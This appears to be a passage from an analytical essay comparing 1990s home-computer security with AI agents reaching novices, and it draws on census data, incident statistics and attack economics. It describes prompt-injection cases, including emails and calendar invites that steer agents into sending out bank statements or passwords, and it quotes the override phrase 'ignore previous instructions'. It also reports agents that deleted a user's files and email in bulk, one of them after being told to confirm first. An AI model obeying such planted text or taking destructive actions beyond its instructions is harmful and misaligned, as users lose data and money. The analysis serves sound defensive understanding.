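# What the Spread of Computing to Novices Predicts for the Security of AI Agents

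## How computing reached novices, and how AI agents are reaching them now

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a mailbox, files or a command line. Programmers were the first to use agents heavily. Since late 2025 agents have also been reaching novices, meaning users without professional training in software or security. Several people who follow computer security have compared this with the years when personal computers and the internet reached ordinary homes. Those years brought viruses, worms and online fraud to people who had little idea how to defend themselves. Whether that history applies to agents depends on what caused those problems and whether the same causes are present now.

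### From specialists to households

The US Census Bureau began asking households about computers in 1984, when about one in twelve had one, and about the internet in 1997. *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (Day, Janus and Davis, 2005) gives the whole series up to October 2003.

| Year | Households with a computer (%) | Households with internet access (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8.2 | – |
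| 1989 | 15.0 | – |
| 1993 | 22.8 | – |
| 1997 | 36.6 | 18.0 |
| 1998 | 42.1 | 26.2 |
| 2000 | 51.0 | 41.5 |
| 2001 | 56.3 | 50.4 |
| 2003 | 61.8 | 54.7 |

The gap between the columns matters as much as the growth. In 1997, fewer than half of the households that owned a computer had anyone using the internet. By 2003, 88 percent of households with a computer had internet access at home. Within six years the typical home computer had gone from being unconnected to being on the internet, and the person looking after it was still whoever in the family had bought it.

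In 2003, 95 percent of family households with incomes of $100,000 or more had a computer, compared with 41 percent of those with incomes below $25,000. The share was 35 percent among householders aged 65 and over and 28 percent among those who had not finished high school. The people who had yet to adopt computers were therefore older, poorer and less educated, on average, than those who already had. Fear of attack does not seem to have deterred many of them. Of the households without internet access, 39 percent told the Bureau that they did not need it or were not interested, and only 1 percent cited privacy and security concerns.

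### Why any program could touch any file in Windows 95

Microsoft put Windows 95 on sale in August 1995, in the middle of this climb. Much of its design went back to MS-DOS, the system that came with IBM's first personal computer in 1981. Trent Jaeger explains in the textbook chapter *Security in Ordinary Operating Systems* that Microsoft designed for a single user on a machine with no network connection, so it did not include security as a feature. Users managed their own machines and installed programs as they bought them. Then the web arrived, along with email and easy downloads, which the system had not been designed to handle.

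To keep a program away from a file, an operating system has to record who may open that file and check the record each time a program asks. Unix, the older system common in universities, does this with an owner and a few permission bits attached to every file. Windows NT, Microsoft's system for business customers, had similar controls from its initial design, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT Security*. Windows 95 kept an extended version of the DOS file system, which held no such record to check. As a result, anyone logged on to a Windows 95 machine effectively had administrator access to all of it, according to UC Davis' *All Access NetBIOS share found*, an entry in a vulnerability catalogue. Microsoft's own comparison of the two products lists user-level security over files as "No" for Windows 95 and "Yes" for NT.

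Memory in Windows 95 was nearly as open as the disk. In *The Elegant Kludge*, a review for BYTE magazine, Kennedy (1995) found that an ordinary program could write to regions where the system kept its own working parts, including the component that managed the file systems. Microsoft could have made those regions read-only, but that would have broken the many older programs that altered data there directly. Kennedy thought most users would notice nothing worse than an occasional crash, and advised choosing Windows 95 for games and old software and Windows NT for reliability.

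Microsoft was already selling the closed design, but to businesses, which often had staff to look after it. Households got the open design because they had games and old programs to run.

NT would not have solved every security problem for a family with one computer, though. Unix-style file permissions follow the user, so a program that Alice runs can open whatever Alice can open. As Jaeger points out, that is good enough only if every program acts in Alice's interest, which stopped being a safe assumption once attackers were supplying some of the programs. NT could protect the system's files and other people's files from a careless user, but any program Alice ran could still open her own letters and accounts. An AI agent is in much the same position as those programs, because it too acts with its user's rights.

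### What an agent does with its permissions

A permission is a right the user gives an agent or program to read, change, send or spend something. Suppose someone asks an assistant to pay the electricity bill that came this week. The assistant uses its permission to read mail to search the inbox and find the message with the amount and a link. It then uses its permission to control the browser to open the supplier's site, where the user is already logged in. Finally, it uses its permission to spend to fill in the saved card and submit the payment. No programmer wrote out this sequence beforehand. The language model produces each action from the text so far, which grows to include the request, the email and the web page.

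Each of these permissions looks modest by itself, but together they let the assistant send what it finds in the mailbox to any website it can open. Anybody can send an email, so some of the text that steers the assistant comes from strangers. Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads that the agent obeys as if its user had written it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer the night's email. One message contains text that leads the agent to look for bank statements and send them to the attacker.

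The user could refuse the permissions, but then the assistant couldn't pay the bill. In *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025), Srini Devadas, a computer scientist at MIT, says that the assistant needs the user's data and privileges to be useful, and that if attackers trick it, "it is as if you were tricked."

### Agents that a company runs, and OpenClaw

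ChatGPT Atlas, the subject of Nolan's article, is a browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an agent mode in which the agent views pages, clicks and types inside the user's browser. OpenAI chooses the model, writes the software around it and looks for attacks across all users. It has built monitors it can update quickly when a new attack appears. The agent pauses for confirmation before a purchase, and a "logged out" mode lets it work without the user's accounts.

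The programmer Simon Willison, a persistent critic of browser agents, counts this central position as an advantage. He argues in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) that a company able to watch its whole user base can limit how long a new attack stays useful, though not in time to protect the first users it reaches. Users still have to make many decisions themselves. George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan how easy it was to import every password and the whole browsing history from Chrome, and doubted that people realised what they were handing over.

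OpenClaw leaves far more to the user. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version under another name in November 2025. It spread rapidly in January 2026 and took its present name at the end of that month. Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the site where programmers share code. It is free, and anyone may copy or alter it. Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, explains that OpenClaw is a harness for an AI model, not a model itself. The harness provides instructions for breaking a goal into smaller tasks, connections to other software, and a memory of what the agent has already done. The user chooses a model from an AI company to use with it. The agent runs on the user's own computer and often receives instructions through a messaging app.

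OpenClaw can also act unprompted, and it is most useful with access to everything (Krebs on Security, 2026). James Wilson, a technology editor quoted in the article, would run such an agent only inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer walled off from the real one), on an isolated network with strict firewall rules. He suspected that a lot of people were "just spinning this up on their laptop." One of OpenClaw's maintainers had warned in January that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line.

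Mark Nottingham's essay *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* (2026) compares this with the web browser. A browser limits what any website can do to the machine, and the limits are the same for every user, so nobody has to negotiate with each site alone. Agents don't yet have a settled role like the browser's. Nottingham remarks that with OpenClaw, people install on purpose what they used to call malware.

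### "Raise a lobster"

Within weeks of the maintainer's warning, the people it was meant to keep away were using OpenClaw. On a Friday afternoon in March 2026, nearly 1,000 people with laptops queued outside the Shenzhen headquarters of Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, and engineers from its cloud division installed OpenClaw for them. Gordon lists students, retirees and office workers in the line, and The Wire China found housewives at similar events. People also queued at Baidu, the search company, in Beijing. Running OpenClaw became known as "raising a lobster", after the project's red logo.

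Companies, local governments and influencers all encouraged the spread of OpenClaw. Alibaba, ByteDance, JD.com and others released their own versions or offered to host the original. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, promised firms with a single shareholder up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in grants, Gordon reports, and the city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for breakthroughs in robotics and industry. Influencers told their followers that agents would replace ordinary apps and urged them to start using agents before it was too late. According to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026), shops in some cities ran out of Mac Minis, the small Apple computers that many people bought to run the agent, and online sellers sold tens of thousands of OpenClaw textbooks in a month. People who could not install the agent themselves could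 pay an engineer 500 yuan ($72) to come and do it.

Disappointment followed quickly, much of it over money. The blogger Yuan Guoxing added up the costs on Weibo, a Chinese social network. A Mac Mini cost at least 4,300 yuan, or a rented server 50 to 200 yuan a month. Users also paid for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill, which could cost hundreds of yuan a day with the best models. The Wire China wrote that some users had also reported that their agents passed personal information or company financials to strangers. When a consultant in Shanghai, surnamed Luo, asked Tencent's QClaw to sort some files into two folders, it permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports for clients.

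Luo's loss involved no attacker. The agent had permission to change files and carried out the request badly. Experts have had the same trouble. Krebs on Security recounts how Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her email in bulk until she reached the computer and stopped it. The history of computer viruses has no equivalent, so a comparison with the 1990s will leave out this kind of failure. QClaw also doesn't fit neatly into a division between agents that companies run and agents that people install, because Tencent made it and packaged it for beginners, but it worked on Luo's files on Luo's machine.

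The official warnings came while companies were still releasing new versions. China's national cyber emergency team listed four hazards, including agents that misread instructions and malicious plugins that steal data. The Ministry of State Security added that criminals could hijack agents for fraud or disinformation. Gordon mentions a Bloomberg report that government agencies and state-owned enterprises had been warned not to install OpenClaw on work devices; according to The Wire China, regulators went further and banned their employees from deploying it. The cyberspace authorities also published a list of good practices, including some for individual users. An institute under the industry ministry began work on standards for "Claw" products, including standards for permissions that users can manage.

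By then the installers were also charging to remove OpenClaw. Cao and Jiang report in *China’s OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* that "Uninstall OpenClaw" was a trending search on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. One Shanghai seller, trading as "mojito lime water", charged 299 yuan ($43.55) per removal and had completed more than ten. That is too few to show that users across China had changed their minds. The reporters had evidence from queues, prices and search terms, but no data comparable to the Census series, so it remains unclear how many novices kept the agent. The paid removals do show that some people had given an agent free access to their computer without knowing how to uninstall it.

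Many of those who stayed moved to Chinese companies' versions and hosted services, which Global Voices reports they saw as safer or more controlled. OpenClaw itself has since become easier for beginners to install. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, looks for AI subscriptions and models already on the computer, sets up what it can without asking, and drops unneeded choices from the first installation. *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes these changes and judges that the product is now closer to the habits of ordinary users, although its headline calls OpenClaw "nearly cold". Easier installation removes one obstacle that had kept novices out, but it does not by itself make the agent safer once it is running.

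### The case for the comparison

Steve Newman made the best-known version of the argument in 2025, in Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*. Windows 95 let any program do anything to any data, and developers relied on that, so closing it off would have broken thousands of programs. Microsoft and the antivirus companies could only block one trick at a time. When antivirus software began checking whether program files had grown longer, a sign of infection, the "Chernobyl" virus hid its code in unused gaps inside the file, which kept the length the same. It infected sixty million computers, by an estimate Newman cites. Solving the problem required a different operating system, and moving everyone onto the NT line took until Windows XP became common in the 2000s.

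Newman argues that agents are insecure "for precisely the same reason": they are general-purpose and can do almost anything. The essay cites researchers who demonstrated 14 attacks on assistants built on Google's Gemini model, using only ordinary shared documents, emails or calendar invitations. Newman acknowledges that the two cases differ. Defenders now have decades of practice at spotting malicious activity, but attackers can generate variations automatically. Secure operating systems were also well understood in 1995, while Newman knows of no equivalent for agents.

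On 22 October 2025, the day after Atlas came out, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, posted a long defence of the browser's security on X, which Willison reproduced with comments. Stuckey also drew on the history of the PC, writing that, "as with computer viruses in the early 2000s," everyone needed to understand responsible usage and prompt injection. OpenAI repeated the sentence almost word for word on its website two weeks later. Newman attributes the trouble in the PC years to the design of the system, whereas Stuckey's remark emphasizes what users had to learn.

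Willison thinks the average user never learned to avoid viruses, and that efforts to stop them have worked much better on phones, where the platform tightly restricts what software can do. Willison offers no figures, but if Willison is right, the history that Stuckey invokes is a reason to restrict agents rather than rely on educating their users.

### When a comparison becomes a prediction

The resemblance between home computers and AI agents is not enough to support a prediction. Both reached people who did not understand them, but so did cars and televisions. To predict anything from the PC years, we have to identify a cause, show that it produced the harm rather than merely coinciding with it, and find the same cause in agents. It also helps to check whether anything limits that cause now that was missing in 1995.

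Newman's "same reason" only partly passes this test. Both cases involve broad permission. A virus could reach every file because Windows 95 did not stop it, and a hijacked agent can reach whatever its user has given it access to. But the Gemini attacks also depend on the agent mistaking a stranger's words for its user's, and Newman's account of Windows describes nothing similar. The viruses in that account were programs that did their damage when they ran. Restricting access to files would have limited them, but it would not keep an agent from mistaking a stranger's instructions for its user's.

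The reasons for leaving systems open also differ. Microsoft kept Windows 95 open so that old programs would still run, and old programs eventually fall out of use. People give agents broad access because agents need it to be useful, and that reason does not weaken with time. If anything, the pressure towards broad permissions should last longer than it did in the 1990s.

Serious attacks on AI agents have already come sooner than they did on personal computers. Newman noted that viruses became a serious problem only 10 to 15 years after personal computers went on sale. In 2025 Newman knew of no real attack on agents beyond a few clumsy attempts to sway AI reviewers of research papers, but the essay warned that serious attacks would come sooner this time. By March 2026 Gordon was reporting that attackers had tricked OpenClaw agents into uploading financial information and the keys to cryptocurrency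 wallets. Krebs on Security described an attack that began with a prompt injection against the AI tool sorting bug reports for Cline, a coding assistant, and ended with OpenClaw installed without consent on thousands of machines.

The same forecast doesn't fit every agent. If harm arises because only the owner is responsible for keeping the machine safe, the forecast applies fully to an OpenClaw agent that a hired engineer set up on a retiree's laptop for 500 yuan and then left. It applies much less to Atlas, because OpenAI can change the defences for everyone at once. If harm arises from broad permissions, both agents are exposed.

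## Why attacks follow the number of users

If ten times as many people own computers and criminals break into ten times as many computers, each owner runs the same risk as before. A rising number of break-ins shows that computing became more dangerous as novices arrived only if break-ins grew faster than the number of people or machines that could be attacked.

### Reported incidents, 1988 to 2003

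The longest early count of security incidents comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, formed the center in November 1988 after a security incident on the internet. Organisations under attack reported incidents to the center and got help. CERT/CC published the yearly number of reported incidents up to 2003.

| Year | Incidents | Year | Incidents |
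|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 6 | 1996 | 2,573 |
| 1989 | 132 | 1997 | 2,134 |
| 1990 | 252 | 1998 | 3,734 |
| 1991 | 406 | 1999 | 9,859 |
| 1992 | 773 | 2000 | 21,756 |
| 1993 | 1,334 | 2001 | 52,658 |
| 1994 | 2,340 | 2002 | 82,094 |
| 1995 | 2,412 | 2003 | 137,529 |

CERT/CC's count hardly changed between 1994 and 1997, although Windows 95 went on sale in 1995. From 1997 to 2003 it grew 64-fold, while the share of American households with internet access only tripled. CERT/CC served the whole internet, so the number of people online worldwide is a better comparison, but that also grew far less than 64-fold.

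Some of the rise probably reflects better reporting. In Datamation's *Steep rise in net viruses, software security flaws*, Chad Dougherty of CERT/CC attributed the 2001 jump to greater awareness of what counts as an incident. Incidents also varied widely in size. A footnote to CERT/CC's *CERT Coordination Center Statistics* explains that one incident could involve a single site or thousands and could last more than a year, so a worm that crossed half the internet might add no more to the total than one stolen password. In 2004 the center stopped publishing the figure and began looking for "more meaningful metrics."

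### Dividing by the size of the internet

In the doctoral thesis *An Analysis Of Security Incidents On The Internet 1989-1995* (1997), John Howard reconstructed 4,299 genuine incidents from CERT/CC's records and compared their growth with the growth in hosts (computers connected to the internet). Howard also calculated how many sites were affected on an average day, so that a break-in lasting months would count for more than a brief nuisance. *Security Incidents on the Internet* (1998) summarises the results.

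By that measure, security incidents peaked in 1990 relative to the size of the internet and then grew about 7 percent more slowly than the number of hosts. The fitted line accounts for only 9.4 percent of the variation, so the trend is weak. Break-ins that gave the attacker full control of a machine grew about 19 percent more slowly than hosts. A smaller group of incidents, in which attackers blocked a service or damaged or disclosed information, grew about 9 percent a year faster than hosts.

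Howard's estimates also differ greatly depending on whether the same incidents are divided among hosts or sites. At the 1995 rate, a typical host would be involved in an incident at most once in 45 years, but a typical site, with its many hosts, could be involved about every ten months. Neither figure covers viruses, the main trouble of home computers, because they hardly appear in CERT/CC's records. Howard suggests that people may have raised them on a separate mailing list, VIRUS-L.

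Eric Jardine repeated the exercise for 2008 to 2014 with data from security companies. In *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* (2015), he argued that cybercrime figures should be stated per user or per website, as murders are stated per thousand inhabitants.

| | 2008 | 2014 | Per million internet users, 2008 | Per million internet users, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New software flaws | 5,562 | 6,549 | 3.56 | 2.24 |
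| Hijacked computers in botnets | 9,437,536 | 1,900,000 | 6,042 | 650 |
| Web-based attacks | 23,680,646 | 1,432,660,467 | 15,160 | 489,757 |

The botnet row best supports Jardine's title, because it counts machines that criminals had taken over, and the number of those machines per user fell by 89 percent. Web-based attacks per user rose 32-fold, although the rate had been falling since 2012. The attack count came from the antivirus company Kaspersky, and a vendor's count can also rise when more customers send it reports.

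The row on software flaws is harder to interpret. Each new Windows user is exposed to the same flaws as existing users, so a single flaw can harm more people as Windows spreads. Yet dividing the number of flaws by the number of users makes Windows look safer as it spreads. Jardine would have preferred to divide by the number of programs in use, but nobody knows that number.

The choice of divisor can reverse a trend. Zero-day flaws, which attackers can use before a fix exists, became more common per internet user but less common per website. The number of websites grew more than fivefold over the period while the number of users nearly doubled, so dividing by websites makes almost any trend look better.

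The overall rate of attacks can also rise when novices become a larger share of users, even if experts and novices are both getting safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 percent of experts and 5 percent of novices suffer an attack each year, and that novices are a tenth of all users. The overall rate is 1.4 percent. Some years later the rates have fallen to 0.8 percent for experts and 4 percent for novices, but novices now make up half of all users, so the overall rate has risen to 2.4 percent. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and *Sometimes Three Rights Really Do Make a Wrong* (Jardine, 2017) argues that many worsening trends in security may be examples of it.

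In *The Denominator* (2015), Dan Geer, then head of security at the investment firm In-Q-Tel, accepted Jardine's arithmetic but doubted that an average was the right measure. He argued that harm online follows a power law, in which a few rare events can outweigh all the ordinary ones. If so, several quiet years are weak evidence about the next one.

Geer's example is the Nimda virus of September 2001, which spread in five ways and left a back door on each machine it infected. An older virus that made modems dial 911 repeatedly was still available online. Geer thought emergency lines across the United States could have failed by morning if somebody had sent that virus through Nimda's back doors. Nobody did, so the near miss does not appear in any incident rate.

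The larger difficulty in studying the spread of computing to novices is that Howard's data stop in 1995 and Jardine's start in 2008. Most of the American households that went online did so between those years, and only CERT/CC's raw count of reported incidents covers that period. Reported incidents grew faster than the number of users during that time, but we can't tell from the count how much of the difference was real danger and how much was better reporting.

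### What an attack has to earn

There is a reason to expect attacks to grow faster than users even if nobody becomes more careless. Let N be the number of users an attack reaches, s the share of them on whom it succeeds, v the attacker's gain from each victim, and C the fixed cost of preparing the attack. The campaign pays when

N × s × v > C.

The figures in this table are invented.

| Fixed cost C | Success rate s | Gain per victim v | Users needed to break even |
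|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.1% | $50 | 1,000,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.1% | $500 | 100,000 |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | $500 | 10,000 |

In the first row, a product with 900,000 users is not worth attacking. At 2 million users, the same attack brings in twice what it costs, and other criminals have reason to build their own. Each user then faces several campaigns instead of none, even though users have done nothing differently and the product may be no worse than it was.

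The formula leaves out any cost that the attacker pays again for each user. Suppose every attempt takes ten cents' worth of work. In the first row, the expected gain per user is 0.1 percent of $50, or five cents, so the attacker loses five cents per attempt on average, and more users only increase the loss. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why most internet users are unharmed each year despite weak defences. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog might occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

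Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, separates attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach from attacks that need work on each victim. Herley argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that attackers who work on each victim reach far fewer people and must compensate by finding unusually valuable ones. They can do this only if a few users are much more valuable than the rest and the attackers can tell which they are. Herley concludes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) that defending against every possible attack makes sense for a high-security installation but not for two billion ordinary users.

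Software flaws fit this account. Attackers exploit only a small minority of the flaws on record, so most possible attacks never happen. But if that share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws grows with the total. In a hypothetical example where attackers exploit 1 percent of recorded flaws, doubling the number on record from 50,000 to 100,000 raises the number exploited from 500 to 1,000.

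All this applies to attackers who want money, but some attackers have other motives. The Chernobyl virus wiped people's data and earned its author nothing. Howard's classification of attackers includes hackers who want a challenge and vandals who want to cause damage. A large audience may be enough to attract such people.

### The same calculation for agents

An agent with access to a mailbox, a browser and a saved card raises v, because one successful attack can reach everything the user has connected. The agent may also remove the work on each victim that made finding the dog's name unprofitable. The name is probably in the mailbox, and a hijacked agent can search for it on the victim's computer, using tokens the victim pays for.

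C is falling for reasons mostly unrelated to whether the target is an agent. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July, describes VoidLink, a set of attack tools that one developer built with AI in under a week. The researchers first thought a team had spent several months on it. The administrator of a ransomware group used AI to build the group's management software in three days, but warned the other members that "you still need to understand what you are doing." Check Point sells security products and picked striking cases, so the average saving is probably smaller.

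In the last row of the table, a tenfold rise in v and a tenfold fall in C together cut the number of users needed to make an attack worthwhile from a million to 10,000. If the real changes are anything like that, even a niche agent becomes worth attacking early in its life. Defenders can raise the number of users needed by reducing s.

### One model, many copies

N depends on how many people a single attack can reach, which depends on how similar their software is. In 2003 Geer and six co-authors argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's near-monopoly was itself a danger and that a greater variety of systems was needed. Nearly every desktop computer ran Windows, so an attack that worked on one would work on most of the others, and a worm could spread from machine to machine without meeting an immune one.

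The formula shows why dividing users among different systems would make attacks less profitable. Suppose an attack costs $50,000, earns $50 per victim, and succeeds against one user in a thousand. If a million people all use one system, the attack breaks even. If they are divided equally among ten systems that each need a separate attack, each attack reaches 100,000 people and earns back a tenth of its cost.

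Many agent products send their requests to the same few models, and OpenClaw users who choose different models still run the same harness. Microsoft announced in 2026 that it would build agents into Windows and pair them with OpenClaw, with a full release planned for late that year. Check Point Research therefore expects OpenClaw to reach "a huge share of the world's computers."

The comparison with a Windows worm is inexact, though, because a worm that exploits a flaw usually works on every machine that has it. A language model's response to hostile text depends on everything else it is reading, so an injection can succeed with one user and fail with another who has the same model. Sharing a model also makes repair easier, since a company that fixes its model fixes it for all its users. But Geer's argument about rare events implies that when many users share a model, the average day can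 become safer for years while the worst possible day becomes more damaging.

### Prompt injection found in use

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) is the most thorough count of prompt injection on public websites, and the researchers have no product to sell. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 collection of the public web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions." They then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

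The study found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Those pages belonged to only 285 of nearly 25 million hosts (website addresses). Site operators had planted 81 percent of the injections on their own sites. Another 18 percent were in things like job advertisements and marketplace listings, and under 2 percent were in comments and other posts by users.

Two internet-scanning services brought the total to 15,387. Only 13 of these were attempts to extract data, and nine of those targeted only the AI system's own hidden instructions. Some 8,900 were meant to make an AI system malfunction, usually by producing nonsense; the most common was a request for random numbers. Around 4,100 were instructions to leave personal information or copyrighted text alone, and 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for instance by getting any AI that filled in a form to include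 a particular word. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate, and 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database.

Few of the planted instructions worked. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the injected pages, in 5,200 runs altogether. Small models followed the planted instruction in 4.2 percent of runs and closed commercial models in 0.6 percent. The lower rate is still six times the success rate in the invented example above, but getting a model to print random numbers is very different from getting it to send a stranger money. The experiment also tested models that summarise a page, not complete agents with permissions and safeguards.

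The search has gaps that matter for novices. It could not cover email, private messages or pages behind a login, where a personal assistant does much of its work. It would also miss injections in other languages or disguised wording, and sites that show hostile text only to AI visitors. A careful thief would have good reason to use all of these, so the count of 13 is a minimum.

Google's own search of Common Crawl mostly found website authors who seemed to be running experiments or pranks, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages tried to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year, but Khodayari and colleagues note that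 Google did not estimate how common such pages were at the start.

Check Point Research reported the steepest rise on record. It detected long malicious texts in nearly 1 percent of the prompts it observed in May 2026, about five times the share in March, while the share for short ones stayed about level. More traffic alone would not explain the rise, because it would not increase the share. The company links long texts to web pages and documents that agents read, and takes the rise as a sign that prompt injection is becoming a practical threat. That is plausible, but the data cover only three months and only the systems that Check Point monitors, and a detection is not a successful attack. The report also cites ten real cases, verified by the security firm Forcepoint, of planted text meant to commit fraud, destroy data or steal access keys.

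Check Point's rate is more than a thousand times the share of web pages in the academic count. The two do not contradict each other, because the academic count covers pages that mostly sit unread, while Check Point's rate covers texts on their way to an AI system. Nobody has published the number a novice would want, which is how many agents out of every thousand attackers hijack in a year.

### How long the delay was

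Newman's delay of 10 to 15 years for viruses ended between about 1987 and 1994, if it is counted from the late 1970s as in Second Thoughts. The attacker's calculation suggests measuring that delay in users instead of years. For much of the period, there were few computers to infect, most were not connected to one another, and they held little that a stranger could turn into money. Even at the start of the 1990s, fewer than a quarter of American households had a computer.

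None of those conditions held for agents. Their users were already online, with bank accounts and saved cards, and professional criminals were already looking for ways to break in. The thefts from OpenClaw users that Gordon reported in March 2026 happened within about four months of the software's first version.

Those four months are not directly comparable with Newman's decade, however, because Newman dated the point at which viruses became a serious problem, and a handful of thefts is an earlier stage. Of more than 15,000 injections, 13 were attempts to extract data, so theft by prompt injection on the open web had not become a mass business by October 2025. Check Point's figures may show that change beginning in the spring of 2026.

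The hostile text is older than the agents that novices use, such as ChatGPT Atlas and OpenClaw. Khodayari and colleagues looked up copies of their pages archived a year earlier, and 66 percent already contained an injection. Most of these injections were aimed at automated programs that copy websites.

The delay also seems to differ between products. Check Point's July report describes two hijackings of AI browsers. In one, the browser leaked its user's saved passwords after reading a calendar invitation. Both hijackings were controlled tests, whereas the OpenClaw thefts were real. Central defences may have kept s low enough to make browsers a poor target so far, or criminals may have started with the agents that their owners had left open.

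## Default settings and automatic updates

Most people use a product with its default settings, the configuration it has if the user changes nothing. Novices often never use any other configuration.

Suppose a million people install a program and 5 percent of them change a particular setting. If the setting is unsafe by default, 950,000 people stay exposed to attack. If it is safe by default and the same share change it, 50,000 are exposed. The unsafe default exposes 19 times as many people, even though users have the same habits in both cases.

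*Do users change their settings?* (2011) describes an informal survey in which the usability researcher Jared Spool collected the settings files of people who used Microsoft Word. Fewer than 5 percent had changed any settings. Word's automatic saving was off by default at the time, and users told interviewers they assumed Microsoft had a reason for that. Programmers and designers, however, had changed a great deal. The sample was not random, but the results suggest that the people who correct an unsafe default are mostly the ones who need the least help.

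The people who turn off a safe default are a different group. They want something the default blocks, and they may be novices following instructions they found online. If the default blocks something popular, far more than 5 percent of users will turn it off. If 40 percent did so in the example, 400,000 people would be exposed, so a vendor can't protect everyone just by choosing the strictest setting.

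### Blaster and the Windows XP firewall

Windows XP went on sale in October 2001 with a firewall, a program that blocks incoming connections the user's computer did not request, but Microsoft shipped it turned off. Windows also ran several services that accepted connections from any address, including Remote Procedure Call, which lets programs on different computers call each other. A family with one PC did not need to accept outside connections to that service.

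On 16 July 2003 Microsoft published a fix for a flaw in Windows. The Blaster worm began exploiting the flaw 26 days later, and it spread without victims having to open or click anything. An infected machine picked internet addresses, connected to each one, and sent a request too long for the memory that Windows had set aside. The excess ran as a program and fetched a copy of the worm, which then began picking addresses.

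Estimates of how many computers Blaster infected differ 80-fold. *The Blaster Worm* (Bailey et al., 2005) puts the number at 100,000 or more. Microsoft told CNET in April 2004 that it was at least 8 million, based on data from its worm-removal tool. Researchers who watch a worm's traffic see only internet addresses, and a whole office can share one address, which may explain part of the difference.

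The Internet Storm Center, a monitoring service run by the SANS Institute, measured the average time between hostile probes at a single internet address. It called this "survival time", on the assumption that the next probe would compromise an unpatched machine at that address. Survival time fell from about 40 minutes in 2003 to about 20 minutes in August 2004, which was less time than many people needed to download the fixes. A new PC could be compromised even if its owner went straight to Microsoft's update page. Homes with a router were safer, because most routers already discarded such probes.

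Microsoft's Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, released in August 2004, turned the firewall on by default. *USA Today* and the consultancy Avantgarde left six computers connected to the internet for two weeks, and the newspaper reported the results that autumn. A Windows XP machine with Service Pack 1 and no firewall received about 340 break-in attempts an hour, and intruders took it over nine times. A machine with Service Pack 2 received about four attempts an hour, and none succeeded.

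Service Pack 2 changed many other things, so the comparison alone does not show that the firewall caused the difference. But another machine in the experiment ran the older service pack with a free firewall, ZoneAlarm, and nobody broke into that one either. Six machines are a small sample, though the gap between 340 attempts and four is hard to attribute to chance.

### AutoRun

A firewall can't block a worm that arrives on a USB stick. Conficker, which appeared in late 2008 and infected millions of PCs, spread both through another Windows network flaw and through USB sticks, with the help of a feature called AutoRun. Microsoft had introduced AutoRun in Windows 95 so that a CD would start its own installer. Windows looked on the disc for a small file that named a program, then ran that program. By the 2000s people were sharing USB sticks, and a worm needed only to copy itself and a file of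 this kind to each one.

Microsoft restricted AutoRun to CDs and DVDs in Windows 7, released in 2009. In February 2011 it sent the same change to Windows XP and Vista through its ordinary update service. Holly Stewart of Microsoft reported in June that, by May, infections per scanned computer from malware that used AutoRun were 59 percent below the 2010 rate on XP and 74 percent below it on Vista. Microsoft put the reduction between February and May at 1.3 million infections.

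These figures deserve some suspicion because the vendor was measuring its own fix. The removal tool that produced them also cleaned the same worms off the same machines every month, which would have lowered the infection rate even without the update. But the drop was large and began when the update arrived, and most of the machines' owners had not known there was anything to change.

AutoRun malware persisted after the update. Microsoft's *Security Intelligence Report* for the first half of 2011, which includes the weeks before the update, attributed 43 percent of the infections its tool found to threats that could spread through AutoRun. Another 45 percent needed the user to do something, such as open a file, and criminals who could no longer use AutoRun could still use that method.

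### Word macros

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. In 1995 Word ran some macros without warning as soon as a user opened the file. That summer the Concept virus used one to copy itself into the template Word used for new documents, so those documents carried it too. It did no damage, and its code included a remark that this was enough to prove the author's point. Microsoft helped spread it by accidentally shipping it on a CD.

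Over the next 27 years Microsoft changed the default several times, sometimes making it less safe. Word 97 displayed a warning and an option to open the document without its macros. Word 2000 blocked macros without a trusted signature and gave the user no prompt. Office 2007 restored the prompt, in a bar above the document, and Office 2010 reduced the decision to one button labelled "Enable Content". In early 2011 macros accounted for 0.3 percent of the infections in Microsoft's report. By the middle of the decade they were again a common way to deliver malware, and the documents often included a picture with instructions to press the button.

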